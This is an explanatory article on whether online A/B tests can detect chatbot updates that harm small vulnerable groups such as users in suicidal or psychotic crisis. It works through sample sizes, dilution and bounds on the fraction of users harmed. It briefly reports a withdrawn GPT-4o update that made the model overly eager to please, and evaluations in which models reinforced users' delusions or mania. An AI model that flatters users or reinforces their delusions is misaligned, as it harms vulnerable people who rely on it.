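# Can online experiments catch model updates that harm small vulnerable groups of users?

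## How an online experiment decides whether a model update ships

An online experiment, or A/B test, randomly assigns live users to either a new version of a product or the old one. Web companies have long used these tests to choose between page designs or search rankings. Chatbot companies also use them to test updates to the language model, which can change how the chatbot answers any message. If people with the new model come back more often or rate its answers higher, the company has a reason to release it to everyone.

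A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has many who are in serious trouble, including some who are planning suicide or losing touch with reality. An update that most people enjoy, perhaps because it makes the model warmer or more agreeable, can harm these users. Whether an A/B test would reveal the harm before launch depends partly on the test's statistics and partly on what the company chooses to measure.

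### The mechanics of an A/B test

Software randomly assigns each account, with equal odds, to one of two groups, which statisticians call arms. Users in one arm get the updated model and users in the other keep the current one. Apart from the model, the arms differ only by chance, and with hundreds of thousands of people in each, they will be nearly the same in almost every characteristic, including those the company has never recorded. If 3,000 people in a mental health crisis happen to be in the test, about 1,500 will land in each arm, and the number will seldom be off by more than about 55. Exam season or a frightening news story may change how people use the chatbot during the test, but it affects both arms alike.

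The company then picks an outcome and compares its mean in the two arms. The difference is the average effect:

$$\text{average effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{new}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{old}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the mean outcome over all users in an arm. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the share of users for whom the answer is yes. Suppose each arm has 100,000 users and the outcome is whether a user returns in the second week. If 70.5% return with the new model and 70.0% with the old, the average effect is half a percentage point.

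Some of that half point could be luck, since a different set of coin tosses would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how far the result would typically swing from one set of tosses to another. For two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $n$ users in each arm, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

In the example, the standard error is about 0.20 points, so the observed difference is roughly 2.4 standard errors from zero. By convention, analysts call a difference statistically significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. An update with no effect would produce a gap that large in only 5% of tests. The difference in return rate is therefore significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9 points.

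A result that fails to reach significance is harder to read. The update may have no effect, or the test may have been too small to show one. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and the usual target is 80%. To reach it, the true difference has to clear the 1.96 threshold with some room to spare. Observed differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them will land above the threshold if the true difference sits another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The true difference must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors. Putting the formula for $SE$ into that condition and solving for $n$ gives the standard sample-size formula for comparing two proportions:

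$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \, \left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

- $n$ is the number of users needed in each arm.
- $p_1$ is the share with the outcome under the old model, and $p_2$ is the share under the new one.
- $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, the threshold for two-sided significance at the 5% level.
- $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84, the extra distance that gives 80% power.

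With these values, the squared bracket is about 7.85. Detecting a rise in the return rate from 70.0% to 70.5% requires about 131,000 users per arm. The test above had only 100,000 per arm, which gave it a power of about 69%, so it had about a 31% chance of missing a rise of this size. Detecting half that rise requires about 526,000 users per arm, roughly four times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Companies with very large user bases can therefore detect and act on improvements too small for any individual user to notice.

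Companies usually track many outcomes in one test. A success metric is one the update is meant to improve, such as the return rate or the share of answers with a thumbs-up. A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse by more than a set amount, such as reply time or the crash rate. A simple decision rule is to ship the update if the success metric rises significantly and no guardrail metric worsens beyond its limit. Both kinds of metric are normally averages over everyone in an arm, so the rule protects people in a crisis only if the company tracks a metric that changes when they are harmed.

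Even after a good result, the company can release the update through a staged rollout. It gives the update to a growing share of users, say 1%, then 10%, then 50%, and checks the metrics between steps. A bad update then reaches fewer people before the company stops it, provided that the harm shows up in the metrics before the next step.

### What OpenAI checks before a ChatGPT update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) is the most detailed public description of this process for a chatbot. The company published it after withdrawing an update that had made its model GPT-4o too eager to please. By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them, and then ran several kinds of checks on the combined model.

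Offline evaluations test a model on prepared or simulated conversations, without live users. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Its own experts also talked to each candidate model to look for problems that the scores might miss, which staff called "vibe checks". These experts knew OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

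Safety evaluations could block a launch. They dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested how its models answered in high-stakes situations, including questions about suicide and health. It also evaluated models for hallucination and deception, but used those evaluations more to track progress than to block releases. OpenAI also tested frontier models for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and internal and external teams tried to make these models misbehave.

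OpenAI ran a small A/B test only on candidates that had passed the safety checks. In the test, it looked at "aggregate metrics such as thumbs up / thumbs down feedback", users' preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. As OpenAI described the process, then, it relied on offline tests and expert testers to protect users in crisis, and used the A/B test to judge the commercial appeal of a model it already believed to be safe. The rollout that followed could also be quick. OpenAI began giving the April 2025 update to users on a Thursday and finished on the Friday.

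The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good, to add a trial phase for volunteers, and to improve both its offline evaluations and its A/B tests. It did not say which new signals the A/B tests would include. Of its later additions, it has described the offline ones in most detail. In October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety testing of future models. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open set of realistic mental health conversations for testing models, which the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Some of its system cards, the safety documents that accompany model releases, have also included measurements from live use.

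Other developers seem to have published much less about how an experiment on live users affects a release decision. More is public about how their models behave in offline tests. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. Transluce generated more than 50,000 conversations between these models and 157 simulated users, many of them difficult cases involving suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and used automated judges to score the replies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for an older group that included GPT-4o.

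In a simulation, the same user profile can talk to both the old model and the new one, which is impossible in a live test. As Transluce pointed out, no two real users have the same conversation, so an A/B test has to average over large groups. But a developer can't learn from a set of deliberately hard cases how often the bad reply will reach a real person. Outside evaluations of finished models also don't show what their makers tested before launch, or what result would have led them to hold the model back. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* attributes much of the public's ignorance about how chatbots affect mental health to "intentional opacity" at the big technology companies.

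### How many users are vulnerable

In such a test, a vulnerable group is a small set of users whom a change in the model's behaviour can seriously harm. People in a mental health crisis are the clearest case. Teenagers are also a concern. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers both that failure and OpenAI's first report on teenage use.

The most useful numbers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates the shares of users and messages that show signs of trouble in a given week. The last column below multiplies the user shares by 1.2 billion weekly users.

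| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

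One person can show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. In every row, the share of messages is smaller than the share of users, so a metric that averages over messages will dilute these conversations even more than one that averages over users.

OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot. Catching a useful fraction of them also means getting false alarms, just as a very accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company expected its definitions to change and warned that later figures might not be comparable with these. Because the signs come from text, the table leaves out anyone in a crisis who never mentions it to the chatbot.

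OpenAI does not appear to have updated the shares since, and other researchers have yet to produce a comparable series. In a paper published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2026, McBain and colleagues studied how common mental health discussions are in publicly available AI conversations. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, they called for standardised reporting so that outsiders could track how chatbots perform as models and policies change.

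The number of users, by contrast, is updated regularly. *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (Rocha, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put it at 1.2 billion a week in September 2026. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (DoNews) covered a press briefing in early December at which the company again gave a figure of over 1.2 billion. The last column of the table therefore combines shares from 2025 with a user count from late 2026, and is accurate only if the shares have held steady.

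These figures may also count one person as several users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere. The researchers counted people who log in by account and people who do not by browser cookie, so someone with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could count twice. It is unclear whether the current figure uses the same method. The problem also matters for A/B tests. If a test randomly assigns accounts and cookies to arms, the same person can end up in both, using the new model on one device and the old one on another. Any lasting effect on that person then shows up partly in the wrong arm, which shrinks the measured difference.

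Smaller developers have fewer users to test on. Tech Policy Press cites estimates of 18 to 30 million users for Anthropic's Claude. If 0.15% of them were at risk of suicide, that would be 27,000 to 45,000 people, and a trial on a small sample would include only a fraction of them.

### An invented example

The calculations below all use the same hypothetical test. A company tries an update on 1 million users for two weeks, while another 1 million keep the old model. In each arm, 0.15% of users, or 1,500 people, are vulnerable. During the test, 9% of the vulnerable users with the old model get a harmful reply, compared with 12% of those with the update. Among the other 998,500 users in each arm, those with the update like their model slightly more than those with the old one.

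A harmful reply here is what OpenAI would call an undesired response, one that breaks the developer's policy for a sensitive situation, such as by encouraging a delusion. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, but the example assumes that the company could judge every case correctly.

The group's size comes from OpenAI's one-week estimate for suicidal planning, though more people would probably pass through a crisis over two weeks. The 9% isn't based on live traffic. It happens to match the share of replies that failed OpenAI's automated grading when the company tested its updated GPT-5 model on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm in October 2025. But OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it graded conversations, whereas the example counts people over two weeks. A real rate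 could be well above or below 9%.

If about 70% of users return in the second week, a test with a million users per arm has 80% power to detect a rise of only 0.18 percentage points in this success metric, so the test could show a clear win for the update even if users prefer it only slightly. Among the vulnerable users, 135 get a harmful reply in the arm with the old model and 180 in the arm with the new one, a difference of 45 people in a million. If the company then launched the update to 1.2 billion users and the same rates held, an additional 54,000 people would get a harmful reply every two weeks.

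## What it means to say that an update harms a minority

The invented test compares two separate sets of users, so the difference of 45 people does not show how many the update made worse off. The result could be the same if the update harmed 45 people and helped nobody, or if it harmed all 180 who got a harmful reply with it and helped another 135 who would have got one from the old model.

### Average, group and individual harm

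Statisticians describe this problem by giving every user two potential outcomes. $Y(\text{new})$ is what would happen to that user with the update, and $Y(\text{old})$ is what would happen with the current model. Each user is in only one arm, so the company sees one of the two and never the other. If the outcome is yes or no, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, "the update does harm" can mean any of these:

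- Average harm: users as a whole do worse, so $E[Y(\text{new}) - Y(\text{old})] < 0$, where $E$ is the mean over all users.
- Group harm: users who share some characteristic $x$, such as being under 18, do worse on average, so $E[Y(\text{new}) - Y(\text{old}) \mid X = x] < 0$. The left-hand side is the subgroup effect.
- Individual harm: some users would do well with the old model and badly with the update, so $P(Y(\text{old}) = 1,\ Y(\text{new}) = 0) > 0$. This probability is the fraction harmed.

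Average harm implies that at least one group does worse, and group harm implies that at least one person does. Neither implication works in reverse. Suppose someone could see both potential outcomes for a million users, and the outcome is whether two weeks with the chatbot did the person good:

| Outcome | Vulnerable users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Good with either model | 700 | 690,000 |
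| Good only with the update | 50 | 12,000 |
| Good only with the old model | 200 | 7,000 |
| Bad with either model | 550 | 289,500 |

The update raises the number of good outcomes from 697,900 to 702,750, an average gain of about half a percentage point, so there is no average harm. But among the 1,500 vulnerable users, good outcomes fall from 900 to 750, a subgroup effect of minus 10 points. The update also harms 7,200 individuals, or 0.72% of users, and 7,000 of them are outside the vulnerable group, where the average effect is a gain. A very large A/B test would show the totals for each model and, if the company could recognise vulnerable users, the drop from 60% to 50% among them, but it would never show the 7,200 individual harms.

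If the company counts harmful replies instead, and only vulnerable users can get them, other users' gains can't cancel the harm. The average then moves in the right direction, but only slightly, by 45 people in a million in the invented test.

Most tests for harm start from the hypothesis that the update does no average harm, and raise an alarm only if the data contradict it. Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, proposed a stricter hypothesis for experiments on mixed populations, which is that no group is harmed. If higher outcomes are better, the two hypotheses are:

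$$\text{usual: } E[Y(\text{new}) - Y(\text{old})] \ge 0$$

$$\text{no group is harmed: } E[Y(\text{new}) - Y(\text{old}) \mid G = g] \ge 0 \ \text{ for every group } g$$

Adam and colleagues gave the example of a treatment that has equal and opposite effects on two groups of the same size. The average effect is zero, so a test of the usual hypothesis with a 5% false alarm rate will let the experiment run to its end at least 95% of the time, even though the treatment harms half the participants. In the table above, too, the usual hypothesis is true but "no group is harmed" is false.

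The stricter hypothesis depends on which groups the analyst examines. If the company compares only men with women, both groups may show an average benefit even though vulnerable users are harmed. Rejecting the hypothesis also does not determine who should stop receiving the treatment. Adam and colleagues pointed out that an experimenter may want to stop it only for the group it harms, since stopping it for everyone takes it away from people who would benefit.

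Even a complete set of subgroup effects can miss harm to individuals. In *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) imagined a drug that saves 80% of the patients in one group and kills the other 20%. In a second group, it saves 60% and has no effect on the other 40%. The subgroup effect is 60 percentage points in both groups.

### What a test can reveal about the fraction harmed

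The most useful treatment of the problem for A/B tests is *What's the Harm?* (2022) by Nathan Kallus, a researcher at Netflix and Cornell University. Kallus showed why no experiment, however large, can measure the fraction of users harmed, and worked out the limits between which it must lie. Statisticians also call this fraction the fraction negatively affected or, as in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025), the treatment harm rate.

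The table has four unknown shares, one for each row, but the experiment gives only three equations. The first is that the shares must add up to 100%. The old arm gives the second, because the share of users who do well with the old model, $p_{\text{old}}$, is the sum of "good with either" and "good only with the old model". The new arm gives the third, because $p_{\text{new}}$ is the sum of "good with either" and "good only with the update". More users make the estimates of $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ more precise, but don't add a fourth equation. Kallus proved that the fraction harmed can be calculated only in degenerate cases, where users with the same recorded characteristics all have the same outcome in at least one arm. For example, if nobody ever had a crisis with the old model, the update would have caused every crisis in the new arm.

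The three equations do limit the answer:

$$\max(0,\ p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}}) \ \le\ \text{fraction harmed} \ \le\ \min(p_{\text{old}},\ 1 - p_{\text{new}})$$

If the number of users with good outcomes drops by some amount, at least that many users must have been harmed, which gives the lower bound. A harmed user does well with the old model and badly with the new one, so harmed users can't outnumber those who do well with the old model or those who do badly with the new one, which gives the upper bound. Kallus's bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data equally well.

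Suppose half the users in each arm are satisfied. The company then learns almost nothing about individual harm, because the share of users harmed by the update could be anywhere from zero to 50%. It would be zero if the update changed nobody's satisfaction, and 50% if it made every satisfied user dissatisfied and every dissatisfied user satisfied.

Now suppose the outcome is avoiding a crisis, and 99.85% of users do so with the old model and 99.80% with the new one. The share of users harmed by the update is at least 0.05%, the increase in crises, and at most 0.20%, because only people who have a crisis with the new model can have been harmed by it. These bounds are only 0.15 percentage points apart, but with 1.2 billion users they correspond to 600,000 and 2.4 million people.

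Rare outcomes always produce this pattern. If an update makes things worse, the gap between the bounds equals the old crisis rate, here 0.15%, so it is small when crises are rare. The ratio between the bounds is the new crisis rate divided by the increase. Rarity does not reduce this ratio, but a smaller increase raises it. If crises had risen only from 0.15% to 0.16%, the fraction harmed would lie between 0.01% and 0.16%, a sixteenfold range.

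The same calculation applies to the additional 54,000 people in the invented test. With harmful-reply rates of 9% and 12%, the update harms between 3% and 12% of vulnerable users, which is at least 54,000 people and possibly as many as 216,000 every two weeks.

The high end of these ranges is hard to believe. For the update to cause a crisis in 0.20% of users, it would also have to prevent one in every member of the 0.15% who would have had a crisis with the old model. Crises usually have causes outside the chatbot, so many of the same people would have one with either version. Wu and colleagues formalized this by assuming that a user's two potential outcomes are positively correlated, which lowers the upper bound to $p_{\text{old}}(1 - p_{\text{new}})$. The bound falls by half in the satisfaction example, from 50% to 25%, but only from 0.20% to 0.1997% in the crisis example. Crises are so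 rare that almost no user would have one with both versions if the two outcomes were unrelated, so ruling out a negative correlation excludes very little. Assuming a correlation of at least 0.5 would lower the upper bound to about 0.11% by the same paper's formula, but no A/B test can check that assumption.

#### How user characteristics narrow the range

A safer way to narrow the bounds is to calculate them separately for users with different characteristics, such as age or past use, and add up the results. If $w_x$ is the share of users with characteristics $x$, and $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ are their rates of good outcomes, then

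$$\sum_x w_x \max(0,\ p_{\text{old}}(x) - p_{\text{new}}(x)) \ \le\ \text{fraction harmed} \ \le\ \sum_x w_x \min(p_{\text{old}}(x),\ 1 - p_{\text{new}}(x))$$

Suppose half the users in each arm are satisfied, and the users come from two equally large groups. In the first group, 90% are satisfied in each arm, so only the 10% who are dissatisfied with the update can be worse off. In the second, 10% are satisfied in each arm, so only the 10% who were satisfied before can be worse off. Analyzing the groups separately therefore lowers the upper bound on the share of users harmed from 50% to 10%.

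For rare crises, knowing users' characteristics mainly helps raise the lower bound. Suppose 10% of users are under 20 and their crisis rate rises from 0.60% to 1.55%, while everyone else's falls from 0.10% to 0.05%. The overall rates are still 0.15% and 0.20%. But the increase among users under 20 amounts to 0.095% of all users, so the update harms at least that share, nearly twice the earlier minimum of 0.05%. The upper bound stays at 0.20%. It would fall only if the company found a group in which fewer people avoid a crisis with the old model than have one with the update, which in practice means a group where most people have crises.

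Kallus applied the method to data from a real experiment on job-seekers in France, who got standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the share of people in work within six months. Without further information, the lower bound on the fraction harmed was therefore zero. When Kallus included job-seekers' characteristics recorded beforehand, the bound rose above zero and stayed there after allowing for sampling error. Some people who would have found a job with private counselling must have stayed unemployed with public counselling, even though the average had improved. The characteristics were only moderately informative, and the result did not identify the people harmed.

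The lower bound is positive only if the update's average effect is negative in at least one subgroup. An A/B test can therefore prove that individuals were harmed only by proving that a group was harmed on average. If the overall average rises, a company that records nothing relevant about its users cannot prove either.

### The average effect on the worst-affected users

A bad evening and a psychotic episode count equally toward the fraction harmed if both are classed as bad outcomes. With a score for how badly people fare, we can also ask how much the update hurts the 1% or 10% of users it harms most. Kallus's *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) measures this with the conditional value at risk, a concept from finance. Here it is the average individual effect, $Y(\text{new}) - Y(\text{old})$, among the share $\alpha$ of users with the worst effects.

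Nobody can do the ranking directly, because nobody observes both outcomes for any user. Comparing the lowest-scoring tenth of one arm with the lowest-scoring tenth of the other does not solve the problem, since they need not be the same kind of people. Suppose wellbeing scores follow a bell curve in each arm, with a standard deviation of 1, and the update raises the mean by 0.1. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth is then

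$$0.1 - 1.75\sqrt{2 - 2\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a user's scores with the two models. If $\rho$ is 1, everyone gains 0.1. If it is 0.9, the worst-affected tenth lose 0.68 on average, a serious decline. The two arms look exactly the same in both cases, and the lowest-scoring tenth of the new arm scores 0.1 higher than that of the old arm.

User characteristics again give a partial answer. The company can rank users by the average effect among people like them, then average those effects over the worst-ranked share. Kallus proved that the true effect on the worst-affected users is at least as bad as this average, and it can be far worse. A company that could recognise the vulnerable users in the table would know that the worst-affected 0.15% of its users lose at least 10 percentage points. They actually lose 100, because the update turns a good outcome into a bad one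 for 0.72% of users.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the measure gives little information beyond the fraction harmed. If the worst share includes no one who benefits, the average effect on it is minus the fraction harmed divided by $\alpha$, or minus 1 if the fraction harmed is larger than $\alpha$. In the crisis example, the update causes a crisis for between a quarter and all of the worst-affected 0.2%.

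### Whether individual harm should count

Statisticians have argued for several years about whether the fraction harmed should affect a decision if nobody can measure it, mostly using drugs as the example. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguished two definitions of harm. Counterfactual harm, or individual harm, means that a patient does worse with the treatment than the same patient would have done without it. Interventionist harm, which is essentially group harm, means that the treatment lowers the expected outcome for patients with the same relevant, known characteristics.

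Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argued for counting individual harm. In their simplest example, 10% of patients die in each arm of a drug trial. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. If the drug also relieves pain, anyone would take it in the first case, but many people would refuse it in the second because it might kill them. A policymaker who looks only at averages may consider the two cases equivalent.

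Mueller and Pearl also showed that data on people who choose for themselves can help tell such cases apart. If everyone outside the trial survives, whether or not they take the drug, then patients must somehow be avoiding a real danger, so the drug must harm some people. Before launch, a chatbot company has no ordinary users who choose between the two models. A trial phase for volunteers would provide some, but few would be in a crisis, and the method works only if the A/B test draws on the same population.

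Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang built the medical principle "do no harm" into the decision itself. In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022), they allowed the loss from harming someone, $u_l$, to be larger than the gain from helping someone, $u_g$. Apart from the cost of the treatment, the value of giving it to everyone is

$$u_g \times \text{average effect} \ -\ (u_l - u_g) \times \text{fraction harmed}$$

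If the two weights are equal, the decision depends only on the average effect, not on the fraction harmed. In the table, the update helps 12,050 people and harms 7,200, so it stops being worthwhile once a harm is weighted more than about 1.7 times as heavily as a benefit. A real company couldn't do this calculation, because it wouldn't know how many people were harmed. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore proposed minimax rules, which consider every case that fits the data and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. When they applied such rules to a heart procedure, the recommendations changed substantially with the weights and the policy used for comparison.

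Such caution can lead a company to reject an update that reduces crises overall. Suppose an update cuts the crisis rate from 0.20% to 0.15%, and the company counts each harm as twice as bad as a benefit is good. The data would be consistent with the update causing a crisis in 0.15% of users while preventing one in a different 0.20%. Launching it would then be a net loss of 0.10 points on the company's scale. Holding it back would forgo a benefit of at most 0.05 points. Under a minimax rule that compares these two losses, the company would keep the old model and accept the higher crisis rate.

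Sarvet and Stensrud made this objection in general terms, arguing that if the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm will usually let more people die. They also objected that nobody can check such a policy afterwards, since no patient learns what the other treatment would have done. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, called the approach of Pearl and others "dangerously misguided".

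This objection is stronger for chatbots, because their replies are partly random. Suppose an update changed nothing, so both arms used the same model, and each vulnerable user had an independent 9% chance of a harmful reply in each arm. About 8% of vulnerable users would still get a harmful reply only in the new arm, and would count as harmed by the update.

Counterfactual harm can even rank treatments in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, constructed an example with three options for latent tuberculosis:

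- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients die and the rest keep the latent infection.
- With strong antibiotics, half recover with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
- With weak antibiotics, one-sixth recover without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form.

Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics help at least as many as they harm compared with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The same thing could happen to a company that compares each update only with the version before it. Every update might help more users than it harmed, and the last model could still be worse for most users than the first.

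The latest defence is *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* by Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026). They proved that preferences of this kind are consistent if the decision-maker ranks complete descriptions of what would happen to each person under every option. Inconsistencies can appear when the decision-maker looks only at the outcomes that occur and compares options in pairs.

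Koch and colleagues also answered an objection by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who had shown that such preferences could make someone playing Russian roulette choose a one-in-six chance of death over one in seven. Koch and colleagues applied the same odds to cash bail. In their example, bail keeps 86% of defendants from being rearrested, compared with 83% for release. But if the two outcomes are independent, bail also leads to the rearrest of 12% of defendants who would not have been rearrested if released, so a judge might reasonably refuse to impose it. The example shows that weighing individual harm can be rational, but not that anyone can measure it. A trial can always determine the expected value of such preferences only if they depend on the results of each arm separately.

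The two camps disagree less about how to detect harm. Mueller and Pearl described a drug that raises survival by 28 percentage points among both men and women, and used data on patients' own choices to show that it kills 21% of men. They presented this as a danger that only counterfactual reasoning could reveal. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, found the same danger using group averages. The 30% of men who would not have chosen the drug are 70 percentage points more likely to die if they get it, and 70% of 30% is 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud also proved that, when analysts use the same data, the two methods detect harm in exactly the same cases. In the table of a million users, neither method would detect the harm to the 7,000 people outside the vulnerable group unless the company had recorded something that distinguished them from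 other users.

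## How many users a test needs to see a rare harm

A company that can recognise its vulnerable users also needs enough of them in the test. If they make up 0.15% of users, an arm of 100,000 people contains only 150 of them. Whether 150 or even 1,500 are enough depends largely on the metric, because if it covers everyone in the arm, the other users' results can hide harm to this group.

### How other users dilute the harm

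Suppose an update changes an outcome by $d$ for a group that makes up a share $w$ of users, and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect over all users is then

$$\text{average effect} = w \times d + (1 - w) \times 0 = wd$$

Experimenters call this dilution. If satisfaction falls by 10 percentage points among vulnerable users, it falls by only 0.015 points among all users.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the outcome, and assume that it is the same for vulnerable users as for everyone else. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the sample-size formula gives the number of users needed in each arm:

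$$n_{\text{all users}} = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{w^2 d^2} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{labelled group}} = \frac{1}{w} \times \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

The formula on the right applies when a company labels the vulnerable users before the test and compares only them. The company needs $15.7\,\sigma^2/d^2$ vulnerable users in each arm, so it must enrol $1/w$ times that many people. Comparing all users instead multiplies the required enrolment by another factor of $1/w$, which is 667 for a group that makes up 0.15% of users.

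Suppose half of all users are satisfied with the old model, and the update lowers that share to 40% among vulnerable users. If labels show which users are vulnerable, the company needs about 385 of them per arm to detect the drop, which means about 260,000 users per arm in total. Without labels, it needs about 174 million users per arm, so the two arms would include 29% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. An unlabeled test with 1 million users per arm would show a statistically significant fall in satisfaction about 4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an update that changed nothing.

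Even 174 million users would be enough to detect the harm only if everyone else's satisfaction stayed the same. If their satisfaction rose by 0.015 points, the gain would cancel out the harm in the average.

Dilution is a familiar problem at web companies, though usually with much larger groups. At LinkedIn, according to *SQR* (2018), 60% of experiments affected less than 10% of active users, so the real sample was far smaller than one would expect from the site's traffic. Companies usually deal with this by analysing only the users who "triggered" the change, meaning those who reached the part of the product that differs between the arms. To estimate the effect on the whole product, they can multiply the effect among triggered users by those users' share of all users. *Zero to Hero* (2021) calls this trigger-dilute analysis, and it is more precise than comparing all users.

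A new language model is harder to test this way, because every user who sends a message triggers the change. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) narrows the trigger to cases where the old and new versions produce different outputs. Finding every such case takes a lot of resources, so the paper proposes checking a sample, and shows that the resulting bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample's size. But two chatbot models will word almost every reply differently, so the company would have to look for differences that matter, for instance by having both models answer the same messages and grading the replies.

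### Counting an event that happens only to vulnerable users

The penalty nearly disappears if the metric is an event that almost never happens outside the vulnerable group, such as a harmful reply. Other users have a value of zero in both arms, so they add hardly any noise. In the invented test, the standard error of the difference in harmful replies is about $\sqrt{135 + 180} \approx 17.7$ people, so the 45 additional cases are 2.5 standard errors from zero. If the company compares only the 1,500 vulnerable users in each arm, the rise from 9% to 12% is 2.7 standard errors from zero, only slightly better.

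| Users per arm | Vulnerable users per arm | Expected harmful replies, old and new | Power with labels | Power without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 | 13.5 and 18 | 13% | 12% |
| 300,000 | 450 | 40.5 and 54 | 31% | 28% |
| 1 million | 1,500 | 135 and 180 | 76% | 72% |
| 2 million | 3,000 | 270 and 360 | 97% | 95% |

To reach 80% power, the company needs about 1.09 million users per arm with labels and 1.22 million without. Going without labels therefore raises the number of users needed by 12%, rather than multiplying it by 667. The choice of metric matters more than whether the company knows who is vulnerable.

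*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) draws the same distinction between "fully-covered" metrics, which can change only among affected users, and "partially-covered" ones, which also include other activity. Unaffected users dilute the relative change only in partially-covered metrics. Harmful replies rise by a third whether the company divides them by the number of vulnerable users or by the number of all users, but the relative fall in satisfaction shrinks from 20% among vulnerable users to 0.03% among all users. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) adds that including unaffected users can make the result of a small test less variable if their own responses vary little.

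Even a few false cases among users outside the group weaken this exception. A company with over a million users per arm would have to find harmful replies with software, which will sometimes flag a harmless one. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000 users outside the group, each arm gains about 100 false cases, and the power of the million-user test without labels falls from 72% to 51%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the power falls to 15%, and the company would need 9 million users per arm to get back to 80%. Labels then become valuable again, because the company can ignore any flag on a user outside the group.

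### Why the number of events matters more than the number of users

In *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016), Amir Najmi, a statistician at Google, explained why very large web services can still be short of information. He measured how much information each user contributes with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The higher the coefficient, the less one observation reveals about the average. The coefficient is about 0.05 for women's heights in the United States, and 4.4 for comments on a news site where 5% of visits lead to a comment. For an event with probability $q$ it equals $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, so it is about 86 for the harmful replies in the invented test.

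The required number of users is proportional to the square of this figure, and for rare events the sample-size formula becomes very simple. If the update raises the rate of the event by a fraction $r$, the old arm must contain about this many events for 80% power:

$$\text{events needed} \approx \frac{7.85\,(2 + r)}{r^2}$$

The number of users doesn't appear in the formula, but the company needs enough of them to produce that many events. The table below assumes two-week rates of 135 harmful replies per million users, as in the invented test, and 5.4 suicides per million, a figure explained later. The figures in the last row are rough because the formula assumes more than a handful of events.

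| Increase caused by the update | Events needed in the old arm | Users per arm, harmful replies | Users per arm, suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,648 | 12.2 million | 307 million |
| 33% | 165 | 1.2 million | 31 million |
| 50% | 78 | 580,000 | 15 million |
| 100% | 24 | 174,000 | 4.4 million |

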